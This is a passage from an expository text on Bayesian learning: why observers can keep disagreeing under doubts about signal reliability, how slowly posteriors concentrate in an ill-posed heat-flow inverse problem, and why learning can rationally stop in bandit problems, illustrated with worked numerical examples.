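Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, prove a version of this for any finite number of states and signals, provided the densities are continuous and positive everywhere. Infinitely many strips therefore multiply the odds of a leak by a single finite number, fA(r) / fB(r).

Suppose both residents have fA(r) = 2r and fB(r) = 2(1 − r). They expect more red strips if there is a leak, but they don't rule out any share of red strips in either state. If two thirds of the strips turn red, the ratio fA(r) / fB(r) is 2. The suspicious resident's probability of a leak ends at 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75 and the trusting resident's at 0.6 / 1.3 = 0.46. The next table compares them with residents who have the same priors but know that strips turn red two thirds of the time with a leak and one third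 of the time without.

| Strips (red) | Suspicious, reliability unknown | Trusting, reliability unknown | Suspicious, reliability known | Trusting, reliability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (2) | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 30 (20) | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 300 (200) | 0.749 | 0.460 | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 |
| Limit | 0.75 | 0.46 | 1 | 1 |

In this example, an endless series of strips of unknown reliability provides exactly as much evidence as three strips of known reliability. The residents' probabilities start 0.30 apart and end 0.29 apart, and the gap between their log odds does not change.

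### Knowing the reliability

As the table shows, exact knowledge of the two chances restores agreement, but less can be enough. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006), an earlier version of the work, proved that two observers expect to agree if both are certain that the signals point the right way more than half the time, even if they have quite different opinions about the exact rates. Given that certainty, if more than half the strips turn red, fB is zero at the observed share, so the odds on a leak grow without limit.

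Suppose the residents are sure that two thirds of strips turn red if there is a leak and one third if there is not. If 270 of 300 strips then turn red, their odds on a leak rise by a factor of 2^240, but they still forecast that two thirds of future strips will be red, even though 90 percent have been so far. Acemoglu and colleagues object that such observers blame every surprise on chance and never question their model.

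Observers who are certain of different limits on reliability can also reach opposite conclusions, as in an example adapted from the same paper. One resident is sure that strips are right at least 75% of the time, whether or not there is a leak. The other agrees that at least 75% turn red when there is a leak, but is sure that at most 1% do when there is none. If 24.5% of the strips turn red, the first resident becomes certain that there is no leak, and the second becomes certain that there is one, because that result is more likely at a true rate of 75% than at a rate of 1%.

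### Uncertainty that shrinks towards zero

The main result of Acemoglu and colleagues is that a tiny doubt about reliability can cause more than a tiny disagreement. In a numerical version of their example, the suspicious resident is 99.9% sure that strips are right between 70.5% and 71.5% of the time, while the trusting resident is 99.9% sure that the figure is between 68.5% and 69.5%. Each assigns the remaining 0.1% probability to a hypothesis under which the strips are uninformative, so that every share of red is equally likely with or without a leak.

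Suppose 71% of the strips turn red. For the suspicious resident the ratio fA / fB is about 100,000, so that resident becomes practically certain of a leak. But 71% lies just outside the trusting resident's range, so only the hypothesis of uninformative strips can explain it. The ratio is then 1, and the trusting resident's probability of a leak goes back to 0.3. Beforehand, each resident is at least 99.9% sure of learning the truth and equally sure that the other will not. This still happens if we shrink the doubts and the widths of the ranges towards zero and move the two ranges together, as long as they never overlap.

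The general theorem is that, in any model where observers know how reliable their signals are, replacing that knowledge with an arbitrarily small uncertainty can make both observers nearly certain that their beliefs will end up far apart. An observer with a small doubt about reliability is still confident of learning the truth, but may no longer be confident that the other observer will learn it.

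The disagreement can take a long time to appear. After 100 strips, 71 of them red, both residents are more than 99.9% sure of a leak, because 100 strips are too few to distinguish 71% from 69%. After 30,000 strips with the same share of red, the trusting resident has fallen back to about 30%. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this period of agreement lasts as long as we like if the initial doubt is small enough. Agreement can also end early. In one of their examples, the observers know the probabilities to about three digits, and the expected disagreement starts growing rapidly after about 30 observations. It eventually approaches 5/9, although the priors were only 1/3 apart.

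Additional red strips can lower the probability of a leak if they make an observer doubt the strips. Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with a university president deciding on a promotion, who has heard that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers there impress her, and five impress her more, but 2,000 would make her doubt what she had heard about the journal. Similarly, radioactive residue at three sites suggests a secret weapons programme, but residue everywhere in a country suggests a faulty instrument. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that some disagreement can survive even if a larger share of red strips never lowers the probability of a leak. In that case, the observers give lasting disagreement a positive probability without being nearly certain of it.

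### The tails of the beliefs about reliability

The result depends heavily on the sharp edges of the residents' ranges. With smooth beliefs, it depends on how quickly the density falls away from an observer's best guess. Suppose the suspicious resident's best guess is that strips are right 80% of the time and the trusting resident's is 60%. There is a leak, and 80% of the strips turn red. The trusting resident expected 60% red with a leak and 40% without, so the observed share is 20 points from the first figure and 40 points from the second. The table gives the factor by which this observation raises the trusting resident's odds on a leak if beliefs follow a normal or a Cauchy curve. The spread is the standard deviation of the normal curve and the scale of the Cauchy curve.

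| Spread of the belief | Normal curve | Cauchy curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 403 | 3.4 |
| 0.05 | 26 billion | 3.8 |
| 0.02 | about 10^65 | 4.0 |
| Towards 0 | no limit | 4 |

Far out on a Cauchy curve, doubling the distance from the centre divides the density by about four, however narrow the curve is. The trusting resident therefore ends up no more than 63% sure of the leak, while the suspicious one becomes practically certain. On a normal curve, the same doubling divides the density by a factor that grows without limit as the curve narrows, so both residents become certain of the leak. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that disagreement persists when the tails fall like a power of the distance, as in the Pareto and Student's t-distributions, and vanishes when they fall exponentially or faster, as in the normal.

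Doubting one's own model naturally leads to thick tails, since a normal curve whose spread is uncertain can turn into a t-distribution. But with such smooth beliefs, the lasting disagreement is small when the best guesses are close. For example, with guesses of 71% and 69%, the Cauchy factor is about 400, and the trusting resident ends above 99%. The theorem establishes that some small doubts keep observers far apart, but many, including those of the residents with smooth beliefs, do not.

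### Forecasts merge, conclusions do not

This is consistent with the Blackwell–Dubins theorem on merging. The residents with the densities 2r and 2(1 − r) give probability zero to the same events, and their forecasts of future strips do merge. After enough strips, both expect two thirds of the later ones to be red. But the strips don't settle whether there is a leak, because almost any share of red strips could occur with or without one.

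Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The dispute was about whether the weapons existed, not how often reports of them would appear.

Expecting to disagree also changes what people do before the signals arrive. Acemoglu and colleagues consider an asset that pays 1 in state A and nothing in state B. A potential buyer thinks A has probability 2/3, the owner thinks it has probability 1/3, and the buyer names the price. If both know how reliable the signals will be, they expect to value the asset alike afterwards, so the buyer buys at once for 1/3 and expects to gain 1/3. If they have small doubts about reliability, like the residents, the buyer waits. The buyer sees a 2/3 chance of learning that the asset pays 1 while the owner still values it at 1/3. Buying then would gain 2/3, so the expected gain from waiting is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9.

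### When shared evidence drives Bayesians apart

The residents' gap barely moved, but shared evidence can also widen a gap. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart give an example of an election with four candidates, two from each party. One expert gives candidates 1 and 2, of the first party, chances of 1/6 and 1/4 of winning the election, and candidates 3 and 4 chances of 1/3 and 1/4. The other gives the four candidates chances of 1/2, 1/12, 1/4 and 1/6. Both then learn that candidates 1 and 3 have won their primaries. The first expert considers candidate 1 the weaker of the first party's two candidates, so this expert's probability that the party will win falls from 5/12 to 1/3. The second expert considers candidate 1 the stronger, so the probability rises from 7/12 to 2/3.

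Nielsen and Stewart show that evidence pushes two agents apart on a claim if and only if the agent with the lower probability thinks the evidence is more likely if the claim is false, and the agent with the higher probability thinks it is more likely if the claim is true. For the two experts, the likelihood ratios are 0.7 and 1.43. Agents who give the evidence the same likelihoods can't move in opposite directions, which is why observers of a coin with known possible biases never do.

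Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, cites a theorem of Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff that when a single question has answers ordered from low to high, no shared signal can shift one agent's whole distribution of belief down and another's up. With two questions, the agents can diverge on both at once. Suppose one agent gives probability 3/8 to the liberal position being right on both the economy and immigration, 1/8 to the conservative position being right on both, and 1/4 to each mixed combination. A second agent reverses the 3/8 and 1/8. Both then learn that the mixed combinations are wrong. The first agent's probability for the liberal position rises from 5/8 to 3/4 on each issue, and the second agent's falls from 3/8 to 1/4. Danenberg proves that such a split can persist under unlimited data only if the data do not fully identify the true state.

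In a 1979 experiment, people with opposed views on the death penalty read the same conflicting studies and moved further apart. Psychologists took this as a clear case of irrationality. The examples above show that divergence alone doesn't prove irrationality, though they don't show that the subjects reasoned correctly.

Nielsen and Stewart's consensus-or-polarization law concerns a different failure, in which the data eventually settle every question but one agent gives probability zero to something the other considers possible. Suppose one agent puts half its prior on a coin being exactly fair and spreads the other half evenly over all biases, while a second agent spreads its whole prior evenly. Under the law, the first agent must give probability 1/2 to their opinions merging and 1/2 to their total variation distance rising to its maximum of 1. If the coin is fair, the first agent becomes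 convinced that it is exactly fair, while the second always gives that probability zero. In general, the chance of merging equals the share of the first agent's prior that is absolutely continuous with respect to the second's. Because the strips never settle whether there is a leak, the residents by the river stay 0.29 apart for ever, an intermediate outcome that the law excludes.

Polarization in this sense can be harmless, because both agents still forecast the next toss of the fair coin almost identically.

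### Calibrating the source

One objection is that real observers can test how reliable their signals are instead of guessing, and for test strips this is largely right. The residents could dip 30 strips in water that contains the chemical and 30 in clean water. If 20 of the first group and 10 of the second turn red, and two thirds of the river strips are red, the limiting factor in favour of a leak rises from 2 to 2^11, or 2,048. Both residents then end up more than 99.8% sure of a leak.

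Calibration, however, depends on somebody already knowing which reference samples contain the chemical, usually from another instrument whose reliability the residents take for granted. Many sources have no such reference cases. Checking an informant's past reports, for instance, requires knowing independently which were true.

Watching what other people conclude is a poor way to learn whether a source is reliable. *Learning about informativeness* (2024) studies people who act one after another on a source that may be uninformative. An outside observer is certain to eventually learn whether the source is informative only if an uninformative one would keep those people from ever settling on one action. If they could settle on one anyway, their consensus doesn't prove that the source is informative. Relayed reports are even harder to check. In *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages*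 (2026), when people are slightly unsure how often messages change in transmission, those near the original sources can learn the truth while distant people hardly update, even though everyone starts with the same prior.

The residents must also assume that strips behave in the river as they did in the reference samples. Acemoglu and colleagues note that letting observers seek out information doesn't remove the basic problem unless it makes the state identifiable. Suppose each resident sees a 10% chance that strips behave differently in the river, in which case their original densities apply. After the 60 reference strips, the limiting factor is about 65 instead of 2,048. If unlimited reference testing had instead fixed the two rates at exactly two thirds and one third, and 55% of the river strips turned red, only a difference between the river and the reference samples could explain that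 share. The factor would fall to 1.2, and the residents would end at 0.65 and 0.34.

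## Reconstructing an earlier temperature: evidence that accumulates too slowly

The test strips could shift the odds only by a limited amount. In other problems, every observation favours the truth a little, so the shift has no limit and the posterior converges to the truth. The prior can still determine everything an agent does, because the evidence may take centuries to outweigh it.

### The break-even point

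Suppose an agent gives odds of a million to one against the true one of two hypotheses. If D is the KL divergence per observation, the odds are even after about

n = ln(prior odds against the truth) / D

observations. If D is 0.001, n is 13.8 / 0.001, or about 13,800. A coin that lands heads 52.2% of the time differs from a fair coin by about this much. An agent that saw one toss a day would need 38 years to reach even odds, and another 4,600 tosses to become 99% sure. Halving the gap between the coins would quadruple all of these numbers, because the divergence between similar hypotheses is proportional to the square of the difference.

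The number of tosses needed to first reach even odds varies by chance. When the hypotheses are similar, each observation's contribution has a variance of about 2D, so this number has a standard deviation of about 5,300.

The delay can be expensive even though the two coins are hard to tell apart. Suppose the agent can bet £1 on heads at even odds before each toss, for a fee of one penny. The bet is worth about 3.5 pence after the fee, but an agent that is nearly sure the coin is fair will decline it. By the time its posterior justifies betting, it will have forgone more than £400. If it can only bet on the first 5,000 tosses, it will probably never bet.

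The same formula gives the cost of a prior that penalises complexity. Such a prior gives a hypothesis a weight of 2^−L, where L is the number of bits needed to describe it in some fixed language. If the truth takes k bits more to describe than a false rival, the break-even point is

n = k ln 2 / D

When D is 0.001, each extra bit takes about 693 observations to offset. Odds of a million to one correspond to about 20 bits. If a true hypothesis needs 1,000 more bits than its rival, the length of about 125 characters of plain text, offsetting the difference takes about 693,000 observations.

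### A rod that has cooled

These calculations assume that the truth is one item on a list. When the truth is a whole curve, an agent may learn its broad shape at once but practically never learn its details. The standard example is heat flow. A thin rod starts with an unknown temperature at each point, ice keeps both ends at zero, and heat spreads along the rod. An agent tries to work out the original temperatures from noisy measurements taken along the rod at a later time T.

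Any such profile is a sum of sine waves. Component 1 is a single hump over the whole rod, component 2 has one warm half and one cold half, and component 5 has five alternating warm and cold bands. Knapik, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2011), in *Bayesian recovery of the initial condition for the heat equation*, treat each component separately. If μᵢ is the original size of component i, the measurements amount to

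Yᵢ = κᵢ μᵢ + Zᵢ / √n, with κᵢ = exp(−i² π² T)

where the Zᵢ are independent standard normal errors. The noise variance 1/n is what remains after averaging n separate measurements of the profile, each with variance 1. The factor κᵢ is the share of component i that survives until time T. It falls very fast as i rises, because heat has only a short distance to travel between neighbouring warm and cold bands. T is in units of the rod's length squared divided by the rate at which its material spreads heat. For a copper rod one metre long, T = 0.05 is about seven and a half minutes.

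Suppose the agent's prior for each μᵢ is normal with mean m and variance 1. The posterior mean is then

[nκᵢ² / (1 + nκᵢ²)] × (Yᵢ / κᵢ) + [1 / (1 + nκᵢ²)] × m

This is a weighted average of the estimate from the data and the agent's prior expectation, as with a Beta prior. The two weights are equal when n = 1/κᵢ² = exp(2i²π²T). The table gives the results for T = 0.05.

| Component | Share surviving | Measurements for equal weight | Time at one per second | Weight of the data after a million |
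|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 3 | 3 seconds | over 99.99% |
| 2 | 14% | 52 | 52 seconds | 99.99% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 7,200 | 2 hours | 99% |
| 4 | 0.037% | 7.2 million | 83 days | 12% |
| 5 | 0.00044% | 52 billion | 1,600 years | 0.002% |
| 6 | 0.0000019% | 2.7 × 10^15 | 85 million years | under 0.0000001% |

Every component here is identifiable, unlike the opinions of people who never answer a questionnaire, because κᵢ is never exactly zero. But if two agents have prior means of +1 and −1 for component 5, their estimates are still 1.99996 apart after a million measurements. They disagree about which bands of the rod were warm and which were cold, and will continue to disagree for as long as anyone is likely to keep measuring.

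Their forecasts are nearly identical throughout. At time T their expectations for component 5 differ by less than 0.00001, while a single measurement has a standard error of 1. If we treat +1 and −1 as two exact hypotheses, D is about 4 × 10^−11 per measurement. An agent that started with odds of a million to one against the true hypothesis would need about 360 billion measurements to reach even odds.

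Measuring the rod earlier would have helped far more than repeating the later measurement, but that is impossible once the time has passed. At T = 0.02, about three minutes after the start, the data and the prior would have had equal weight on component 5 after 19,000 measurements instead of 52 billion.

### The logarithmic rate

A posterior's concentration rate is a sequence of shrinking distances εₙ such that, once the number of observations n is large, nearly all the posterior probability lies within a large multiple of εₙ of the truth. For a coin's bias, εₙ is 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many tosses.

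For the rod, the table shows where the rate comes from. After n measurements, the data outweigh the unit-variance prior only for components up to about

I = √(ln n / (2π²T))

With T = 0.05, I = 3.7 after a million measurements and 5.3 after a trillion. The remaining error comes mainly from components above I, and its size depends on how smooth the original profile was. Knapik and colleagues measure smoothness by a number β for which the sum of i^(2β) μᵢ² is finite. The components above I then contribute an error of at most a constant times I^(−β), which is proportional to (ln n)^(−β/2).

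Knapik and colleagues prove that the posterior concentrates at exactly this rate if the prior is at least as smooth as the truth. With β = 2, halving the error means squaring the number of measurements. An agent that has made a thousand measurements would need a million to halve its error, 10^12 to halve it again, and 10^24 to halve it a third time. If the prior is rougher than the truth, its smoothness replaces β in the formula and the posterior concentrates more slowly, unless the statistician rescales the prior as data arrive.

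A better prior cannot fix this. Knapik and colleagues note that (ln n)^(−β/2) is also the minimax rate, the best any method can guarantee over all profiles of a given smoothness. Methods without priors also have to fill in the fine detail by assumption, for example by setting every component above some cutoff to zero.

Learning is typically this slow when the damping is exponential. Agapiou, Stuart and Zhang (2012), in *Bayesian Posterior Contraction Rates for Linear Severely Ill-posed Inverse Problems*, found logarithmic rates for a whole class of such problems. Milder damping slows learning much less. If component i shrinks only in proportion to 1/i^p, the best possible rate is n^(−β/(2β+2p+1)), according to *Bayesian inverse problems with partial observations* (2018). Recovering a car's speed from noisy records of its position is such a problem, with p = 1. With β = 2, halving the error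 takes about 11 times as much data, which is inconvenient but feasible.

### Margins of error that depend on the prior

Whether an agent knows that it can't recover the fine detail also depends on the prior. Knapik and colleagues gave component i a prior mean of zero and a variance of i^(−1−2α), so a larger α means more confidence that the profile was smooth. They asked how often the posterior's credible region contains the true profile in repeated experiments.

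If the prior is smoother than the truth, that frequency tends to zero for some profiles as data accumulate. If the prior is rougher, the frequency tends to one, but the region becomes wider than necessary by a factor that grows without limit. The worst results come from very smooth priors whose variances fall like exp(−αi²). Under these, the posterior mean converges at the best possible rate for any β, but the posterior's spread shrinks like a power of n while the actual error shrinks only logarithmically. The error, measured in posterior standard deviations, therefore grows without limit.

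One of their simulations shows how large this can be at an ordinary sample size. The true profile was 4x(x − 1)(8x − 5), measured at T = 0.1 with n = 10,000. Its largest component, component 2, has a size of about 1.09. With α = 3, component 2 has a prior variance of 1/128, and the data get less than 3% of the weight. The agent's estimate is about 0.03 on average, and its 95% interval extends only 0.17 to either side. With α = 1, the bands were wide and contained nearly the whole true curve in almost every run. Even at n = 100 million, a prior with α = 5 gave a narrow band that was close to the true curve but mostly failed to contain it.

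Knapik and colleagues therefore recommend a prior slightly rougher than the truth. This is sensible, but it requires the statistician to know roughly how smooth the truth is. Smoothness depends on how quickly the high components decay, and the measurements provide almost no information about those components.

Some questions about the rod do not have this problem. *Bayesian Inference for Initial Heat States with Gaussian Series Priors* (2025) credits Giordano and Kekkonen with showing that a wide class of Gaussian priors gives valid margins of error for initial heat states. Their result applies to weighted averages of the profile that give the high components so little weight that the damping does no harm. The simplest example is the size of component 1. The result does not cover the temperature at a single point, because every component contributes to it.

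### How much prior weight near the truth is enough

Schwartz's condition asks only for positive prior weight near the truth, however small, so her theorem says nothing about speed. In 2000, Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart, in *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions*, replaced "positive" with an amount. Let p₀ be the true density, E₀ an average under it, and Π the prior. For independent observations from p₀, they require

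Π(p : E₀[ln(p₀/p)] ≤ εₙ² and E₀[(ln(p₀/p))²] ≤ εₙ²) ≥ exp(−C n εₙ²)

for some constant C. In words, the prior must give at least exp(−Cnεₙ²) to the distributions that lose no more than εₙ² per observation to the truth, where neither the average loss nor the average squared loss may exceed that figure.

The condition applies the break-even calculation to many hypotheses at once. Those near the truth lose about nεₙ² in log-likelihood over n observations, and their low prior weight adds at most Cnεₙ² to that loss. A hypothesis at a distance of M times εₙ loses an amount proportional to M²nεₙ², so if M is large enough, it falls behind however much prior weight it had. In bits, the condition allows a prior under which describing the truth to within εₙ takes up to Cnεₙ² / ln 2 bits. With 1,000 observations, C = 1 and εₙ = 0.1, that is about 14 bits.

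Two further conditions stop a large number of false hypotheses from fitting the data by luck. Part of the model can be set aside if it has very little prior probability, and the rest must contain at most exp(nεₙ²) distributions that are all at least εₙ apart. The posterior probability of everything further than Mεₙ from the truth then tends to zero. Ghosal and colleagues explain that if exp(nεₙ²) small regions cover the model and the prior treats them equally, each gets about the required share of prior probability. A prior that favours some regions gives less probability to others, and learning may be slower if the truth lies in one of those. They admit that no exactly uniform prior exists when there are infinitely many unknowns.

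For smooth problems with finitely many unknowns, this version of the theorem gives a rate of 1/√n times an unnecessary logarithmic factor, which a refined version removes. *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions for Noniid Observations* (Ghosal and van der Vaart, 2007) extended the theory to dependent data and to the kind of noise in the rod problem.

The distances in the theorem of 2000 are between distributions of the data, so fast convergence in those distances doesn't imply that an agent learns the earlier temperature quickly. An agent's beliefs about the temperature at time T can converge almost as fast as its beliefs about a coin, with an error close to 1/√n. But profiles with +1 and −1 for component 5 imply distributions of the data only 0.0000044 apart in Hellinger distance, and 1/√n doesn't fall to that level until n is 52 billion, the figure in the table. Until then, an agent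 can predict the measurements almost perfectly and still have learned nothing about component 5.

### Stable estimation

In most everyday problems the prior fades much sooner than this. In 1963 Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage set out when an agent can replace its actual prior with a flat one and get nearly the same posterior. They called the principle "stable estimation". It requires a range of values with three properties:

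- The likelihood is concentrated in the range, so that the area under the likelihood curve outside it is a tiny fraction a of the area inside.
- Within the range, the prior density varies little, by a factor of at most 1 + b.
- Outside the range, the prior density is nowhere enormously higher than inside, say at most t times its lowest value in the range.

The posterior probability of the values outside the range is then at most a × t. Inside the range, the posterior has nearly the same shape as the likelihood, because the prior multiplies the likelihood by nearly the same number at every value.

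A million measurements of the rod meet these conditions for component 1. If the likelihood peaks at 1, it is a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.0016, and all but about 0.006% of its area lies within four standard deviations of the peak. A standard normal prior varies by 1.3% across that range and is at most 1.7 times as high elsewhere. The posterior probability outside the range is therefore at most about one in 10,000, and inside it the prior hardly matters. For component 5, the same measurements give a likelihood with a standard deviation of 228, while the prior has a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood is therefore nearly flat where the prior is concentrated, and the posterior has nearly the same shape as the prior.

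Coin tossing falls between these extremes. After 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, the density of a mild Beta(2, 2) prior varies by about a quarter across the range within four standard deviations of the observed frequency, so a moderate sample has nearly swamped it. The density of a Beta(40, 10) prior rises almost a millionfold across the same range. After 100,000 tosses it still rises about fourfold, and reducing the variation to 5% would take about 77 million tosses. The conditions are stricter than necessary, since an agent with this prior and one with a flat prior already nearly agree after 100,000 tosses.

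The great advantage of stable estimation is that an agent can check whether its conditions hold using only its prior and the likelihood of the data it has. A theorem about unlimited data doesn't establish whether 1,000 observations are close to enough. The check assumes that the model is right, so it would not have detected the failures of Dalal's prior. The agent must also be able to state its prior density roughly, which is much easier for one number than for infinitely many.

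The conditions fail whenever the prior puts a lump of probability on one exact value, as in a test of whether a coin is exactly fair. Suppose two agents each give fairness a probability of one half. The first spreads the rest evenly over all biases, and the second spreads it evenly between 0.45 and 0.55. They see 532 heads in 1,000 tosses, which is evidence against fairness at the 5% level in a conventional significance test. The first agent ends up about 77% sure that the coin is fair, because most of the biases it considered make the result much less likely than fairness does. The second ends up about 27% sure. If the true bias lies between 0.45 and 0.55, more tosses will eventually convince both agents of the same answer, but the first agent's odds on fairness will stay about ten times the second's.

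## A safe option and an untested one: learning that rationally stops

The agent would have received the measurements of the rod whatever it believed, but often an agent gets evidence only by acting. Its prior then affects which evidence it collects, and under some priors the best plan is to collect none.

### When a trial pays

Suppose a farmer grows a wheat variety that gives half a full harvest every year. A merchant offers a new variety, which on her soil will give either a full harvest every year or nothing every year. Planting it for one season would show which, but she can plant only one variety at a time. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after one-armed bandit slot machines, because each choice brings a reward but gives information only about the option chosen.

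Let s be the yield of the safe variety (here 0.5), p the farmer's prior probability that the new one works, and N the number of years she will farm. If she tries the new variety and it works, she gains 1 − s in each of the N years. If it fails, she loses s once and goes back to the safe variety. Trying therefore pays if

p × N(1 − s) > (1 − p) × s

which rearranges to

p > s / (N − (N − 1)s)

With s = 0.5, the threshold is 1/(N + 1). A farmer with one year left needs a probability above 0.5, one with ten years left needs 0.091, and one with a hundred years left needs about 0.01. A better safe option raises the threshold. With s = 0.9, a farmer with ten years left needs a probability above 0.47.

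Waiting doesn't help the farmer, because a good variety is worth more the earlier she finds it. The threshold rises as the years run out, so if she declines in the first year, she will decline in every later year too.

Economists usually replace the fixed end date with a discount factor d, so that each year counts d times as much as the year before. A gain of 1 − s in every year is then worth (1 − s)/(1 − d), and the condition becomes

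p > s(1 − d) / (1 − ds)

With s = 0.5 and d = 0.9, the threshold is 0.05/0.55, or 0.091 again. The two figures agree because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … sums to 10, so this farmer weighs the future as if she always had ten years left. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, describes the horizon and the discount factor as implicit weights on learning relative to earning.

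A farmer with d = 0.9 and p = 0.05 never tries the new variety. Her probability stays at 0.05 because growing the old wheat gives her no information about the new one. If the new variety would have worked, she forgoes half a harvest every year, although growing it for one season would have corrected her belief.

### Why she is not making a mistake

By her own probabilities, a trial has a 5% chance of gaining her 5 discounted harvests and a 95% chance of losing her 0.5, for an expected loss of 0.225. She may know that her probability will never change and that she will never find out if she was wrong, but this gives her no reason to run a trial she expects to lose on.

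Her neighbour has the same soil and discount factor, but his prior that the variety works is 0.2. He expects a trial to gain him 0.6 discounted harvests, so he tries the variety at once. If it works, he collects 10 discounted harvests to her 5. If it doesn't, he collects 4.5. He reasons no better than she does, and he comes out ahead when the variety works only because his prior happened to be above the threshold for trying it and hers was below.

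The Blackwell–Dubins theorem on merging does not apply to these two, because they no longer see the same data. If she could see his field, their disagreement would end after one season. She would also run her own test if she could plant a tenth of her field with the new variety and learn as much as from the whole field, because the threshold would fall from 0.091 to about 0.011. So her prior is permanent only because any trial has a minimum cost. If she could make the plot as small as she liked at no fixed cost, any positive prior would justify a trial.

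### Noisy harvests and the Gittins index

One season rarely settles such a question. Suppose instead that each year the new variety has the same unknown chance θ of giving a full harvest, and otherwise gives nothing. The farmer has a uniform prior on θ. She should now weigh the next harvest, what she will learn from it, and her freedom to return to the old variety.

The Gittins index, named after the statistician John Gittins, combines these into one number. It is the guaranteed yearly yield that would leave her indifferent between taking it for ever and trying the new variety with the right to switch to the guaranteed yield whenever she likes. Equivalently, it is the highest ratio she can achieve, over all rules for when to stop, of expected discounted reward to expected discounted time. In the simpler problem the best rule is to stop after one failure and otherwise never, so the index is

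[p / (1 − d)] / [p / (1 − d) + (1 − p)] = p / (1 − d + dp)

For p = 0.05 and d = 0.9 this is 0.345, so the farmer would have tried the new variety if her safe one had yielded less than that, even though she expected only 0.05 from the trial season alone.

Gittins proved that, with several independent options and a constant discount factor, the best policy is always to choose the option with the highest index. An option's index does not change while the agent uses another one. Weber (2013) calls these unused options "frozen" in *Bandit Processes and Index Policies*. The index of a safe option never changes, so once the new variety's index falls below the safe yield, it stays below, and the farmer never plants it again.

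This can happen very soon. *Gittens Index* (2019) reproduces values from Gittins's 1979 paper for d = 0.75. With a uniform prior the index is 0.621, which is higher than the safe option's 0.5, so the farmer tries the new variety. If the first harvest fails, the index drops to 0.426 and she gives up for good. If the first succeeds and the next two fail, it drops to 0.464 and she also gives up. In general, she gives up as soon as failures outnumber successes. With d = 0.9, one early failure leaves the index at almost exactly 0.5, and she gives up when failures outnumber successes by two.

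We can use these rules to calculate how often a good variety is abandoned. If θ is above one half, the chance that failures ever outnumber successes is (1 − θ)/θ, and the chance that failures ever outnumber successes by two is the square of that.

| True success rate of the new variety | Chance of giving it up for ever, d = 0.75 | Chance of giving it up for ever, d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 82% | 67% |
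| 0.6 | 67% | 44% |
| 0.7 | 43% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 1% |

The only permanent mistake she can make is to abandon a good variety. If she keeps planting one that succeeds less than half the time, it will eventually fail often enough for her to drop it.

Before planting anything, the farmer can calculate the chance that she will abandon the new variety if it is the better one. Averaged over her uniform prior, this chance is 39% with d = 0.75 and 23% with d = 0.9. Belot objected that Bayesian agents must be certain of reaching the truth, but this farmer is not. She accepts the risk because a more persistent policy would keep some good varieties she would otherwise abandon but also spend more seasons on bad ones, and at her discount factor the expected loss would exceed the expected gain.

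### Rothschild, Easley and Kiefer, and Brezzi and Lai

Economists first studied this problem in retail pricing. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) considered a seller who does not know how likely customers are to buy at each of a few possible prices. The seller learns from each customer only about demand at the price charged. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* credits him with showing that this is often the same problem as a two-armed bandit, in which the agent must learn about both options. Rothschild proved that, with an endless series of customers and discounted future profits, a seller who follows the optimal policy can settle on a less profitable price and charge it forever. Two shops with identical customers and identical priors can therefore end up with different prices if one has unlucky early sales.

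Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied the question more generally. Their agent chooses actions over an infinite horizon with discounting, and can give up some reward now for information that may raise rewards later. They proved that under general conditions the agent's beliefs converge, but not necessarily to certainty about the true parameter. In some problems the optimal policy leads to complete learning, and in others it leaves the agent permanently uncertain.

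The proof of Doob's theorem helps explain this. The first half, which shows that the posterior must converge, holds whatever the agent does. The second half requires endless data that can distinguish the parameter values, and an agent that controls its own data may stop collecting that kind. Its beliefs can stop changing at any point where the action that seems best given those beliefs would teach it nothing new, such as the farmer's 0.05.

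Jacko reports that Brezzi and Lai's *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (2000) generalised Rothschild's result and a later one by Banks and Sundaram. For independent options and discounted rewards, the optimal policy eventually uses a single option for ever, and with positive probability that option is not the best. This can happen because an option's index freezes when the agent stops using it. Suppose the best option starts badly and its index freezes at 0.4. The agent will then keep using another option, with a true success rate of 0.6, as long as that option's index stays above 0.4. It may well stay above 0.4 for ever, since it tends towards 0.6 as evidence accumulates, and in that case the agent never returns to the best option. Jacko stresses that this conclusion is specific to problems with discounting.

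Whether learning stops also depends on whether the options are independent. In *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis studied options whose average rewards all depend on one unknown number, as the yields of several new crop varieties might all depend on the acidity of the soil. If every option's reward depends on that number, the agent learns it under any policy. Even a greedy agent, which always picks the option with the highest expected reward, settles on the best option with probability one. Adding an option with a known average reward can change this. For normally distributed rewards, Mersereau and colleagues proved that both the greedy and the optimal policy then have a positive probability of settling permanently on the known option when another is better. This holds whenever the known option would be the best for some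 value of the unknown number.

### More patient agents

Patience reduces the problem. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) shows that, for normally distributed rewards, the index approaches the d-quantile of the posterior for the option's average reward as d approaches 1. An agent with d = 0.99 therefore values an option at roughly the level that the agent is 99% sure the average reward does not exceed. When evidence is scarce, the posterior is wide, so even after a bad result this level can stay well above the expected average, and the option may still be worth another trial.

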